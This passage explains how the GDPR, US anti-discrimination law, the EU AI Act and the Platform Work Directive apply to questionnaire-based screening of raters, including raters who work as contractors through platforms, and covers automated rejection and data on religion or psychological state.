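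The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers questionnaire scores that can be linked to a person. A developer needs a lawful basis for collecting them and may not collect more than its purpose requires. The regulation also restricts purely automated decisions with significant effects, which could include rejecting every applicant below a cut-off without human review. Data on religion and political opinions have extra protection, which makes it harder to check a test for religious bias, although a developer could use an anonymous survey that it never linked to hiring decisions.

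Many raters work as independent contractors through online platforms, and Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act generally protect only employees and applicants for employment. American courts may still treat someone labeled a contractor as an employee, because they also consider how much control the company has over the work. A separate American law against racial discrimination in contracts protects contractors, but it doesn't cover religious discrimination.

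European rules apply more broadly. The GDPR applies regardless of employment status, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes access to self-employment. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, also protects self-employed people. It prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' psychological state, or to infer their religion or political opinions. It is unclear whether a thinking-style score counts as data on psychological state. Raters outside both the United States and the European Union may have to rely on their own country's law.
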